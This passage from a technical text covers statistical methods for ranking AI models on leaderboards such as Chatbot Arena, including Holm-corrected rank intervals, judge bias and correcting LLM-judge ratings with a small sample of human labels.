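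The Chatbot Arena result therefore mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied. The method also helps find votes worth reading. GPT-5.1, used as an LLM judge, rated both removed votes as untypical of what users prefer. But deleting votes because they look odd and lower the score of the leader's rival would bias the ranking. Evaluators should choose any rule for excluding votes before seeing how it affects the ranking, and apply it equally to all models.

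### Ranking many candidates at once

If 45 models on a leaderboard were equally good, testing all 990 pairs at the 5 percent level would produce about 50 false differences. The usual remedy for multiple comparisons is a stricter threshold for each test.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) uses Holm's procedure, which sorts the results of $K$ tests from the smallest p-value to the largest. The smallest has to be at most 0.05/$K$, the next at most 0.05/($K$ − 1), and so on. Once one fails, neither it nor any after it counts as significant. With p-values of 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.050. The first passes and the second fails, so the third isn't significant either, although it is below its threshold. The procedure keeps the chance of even one false difference among the $K$ tests at or below 5 percent.

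Their method compares each model with all the others and converts the results into a range of ranks. For $M$ models,

$$\text{best rank} = 1 + (\text{models significantly better}) \qquad\qquad \text{worst rank} = M - (\text{models significantly worse})$$

They applied this to 45 models in a public Chatbot Arena dataset, each with more than 2,000 comparisons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with an interval covering only that rank. OpenAI's o3 ranked second, but its interval ran from second to seventh, because one model was significantly better and 38 were significantly worse. GPT-4.1 ranked twelfth, with an interval from ninth to twentieth. The votes don't establish that the second-ranked model is better than the sixth.

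When one model is compared with 44 others and each pair has its own judgments, meeting the strictest of Holm's thresholds takes about $5.1/\delta^2$ judgments per pair. That is only roughly double the number needed for a single planned comparison.

The 95 percent guarantee applies to each model's interval separately, so some of the 45 intervals may be wrong. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the guarantee doesn't hold for a model picked because of its place in the ranking.

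A common alternative is to resample the data many times and record the range of ranks each model takes. In simulations where some models were exactly equal, these ranges contained the true ranks only 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the method with Holm's procedure. The test is demanding because equal models share several ranks and the range has to include all of them. But models at the top of leaderboards, where people look most closely, are often nearly equal.

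More votes narrow the interval around a model's rank for a fixed mix of prompts, but they don't necessarily narrow the range of its ranks across tasks, because a model's true rank varies with the kind of prompt.

### Errors that more labels leave in place

An estimate can miss the true win rate because of random error or because of a consistent bias. If the bias is $b$, the average squared error is

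$$b^2 + \frac{W(1-W)}{n}$$

and only the second term shrinks as the dataset grows. Suppose a judge's taste for long answers adds 3 points to a candidate's win rate. With 100 judgments, the typical error is about 5.8 points, most of it random. With 10,000, it is about 3.0 points, nearly all of it bias. The 95 percent interval now extends only 1 point on either side of the estimate, so it will almost never contain the true value. The larger dataset has a smaller error but a more misleading interval.

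| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Random slips, and chance in which prompts enter the sample | More judgments, preferably on new prompts |
| Prompts unlike those of the intended users | Prompts sampled from those users |
| A few annotators with particular tastes | More annotators from the intended group |
| A judge that favours a certain length, style or developer | A different judge, or a correction from human verdicts |
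| A single wording of the judging instructions | Several wordings with the same meaning |

### Correcting an LLM judge with a few human labels

LLM judges can label thousands of prompts cheaply, which removes most of the random error but leaves the judges' biases. The main weakness of a small set of human labels is random error. An evaluator can combine the two by having people label a random sample of the prompts the LLM labeled.

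Let $\bar{h}$ be the candidate's win rate among people on that sample, $\bar{l}_{\text{sample}}$ the LLM's figure for the same prompts, and $\bar{l}_{\text{all}}$ its figure for all the prompts. A simple combined estimate is

$$\hat{W} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{l}_{\text{all}} - \bar{l}_{\text{sample}})$$

The term in brackets measures how much easier or harder the sample was for the candidate than the full set. Any constant bias in the LLM's verdicts cancels out. Suppose people give the candidate a win rate of 56 percent on 200 prompts, while the LLM gives it 61 percent on those prompts and 62 percent on all 10,000. The sample was slightly unfavourable to the candidate, so with λ = 0.6 the estimate rises to 56.6 percent.

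The best value of λ depends on how closely the LLM's verdicts follow people's. For win rates near 50 percent it equals the correlation $r$ between the two. If the LLM has judged far more prompts than the people have, each human label then does the work of $1/(1-r^2)$ labels:

| Agreement between the LLM and individual people | Correlation | Value of 200 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 220 |
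| 80% | 0.6 | 313 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 556 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 1,053 |

The gain is small unless agreement is high. The two best judges in Han and Kim's study had kappas of about 0.3 with individual voters, roughly matching the first row. If agreement is below 75 percent, setting λ to 1, so that the LLM's verdicts count in full, makes the estimate worse than using the human labels alone. The method also depends on choosing the human-judged prompts at random. If people judge only the short or easy ones, the LLM's bias on the rest can remain.

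Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, propose a more ambitious method that estimates how candidates compare on each prompt. It gives every candidate, prompt and rater a short list of numbers. The score of candidate $i$ on prompt $j$ in the eyes of rater $k$ is

$$\Psi_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \theta_{ir}\, a_{jr}\, \gamma_{kr}$$

where $\theta$ describes the candidate's abilities, $a$ the abilities that the prompt calls for, and $\gamma$ the weight that the rater gives to each ability. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two candidates' scores determines which is likely to win.

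The method first learns the candidate and prompt parameters from a large set of LLM ratings, then holds them fixed and uses the human labels only to estimate the human weights and the cut-offs between response categories. Suppose there are two abilities, which we can call accuracy and style, although the method doesn't name them. On one prompt, candidate A contributes 2.0 for accuracy and 0.5 for style, and candidate B contributes 1.0 and 1.5. An LLM that gives both abilities a weight of 1 scores each candidate 2.5. If the weights estimated from the human labels are 1 and 0.2, A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.3, which gives A a 69 percent chance of winning. With a small human dataset, we can estimate two weights much more precisely than a separate win rate for every prompt.

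Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on one image generation benchmark and two text benchmarks, one of which used Chatbot Arena data. They report that 10 percent of the human labels was enough to recover rankings for separate prompt categories. The method also predicted scores for candidates for which it had received no human labels. The number of labels in that 10 percent depends on the size of the dataset, so a new study can't use the percentage alone to decide how many labels to collect.

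The approach assumes that the LLMs' ratings reflect everything people care about. If people value humour but none of the ratings respond to it, no choice of human weights can capture that preference. An optional last step uses the human labels to adjust all the numbers, but this makes the confidence intervals invalid.

Even without that step, the intervals don't account for error in the numbers learned from the LLM ratings. Maia Polo and colleagues justify this by noting that LLM ratings are cheap, so one can collect enough of them to make the random error negligible. More ratings don't help, however, if a few abilities can't describe the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. The simple correction above doesn't assume they can, but it gives only an average win rate.

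The method also treats all human annotators as a single rater, so its intervals can be narrow even if a different group of people would prefer the other candidate.
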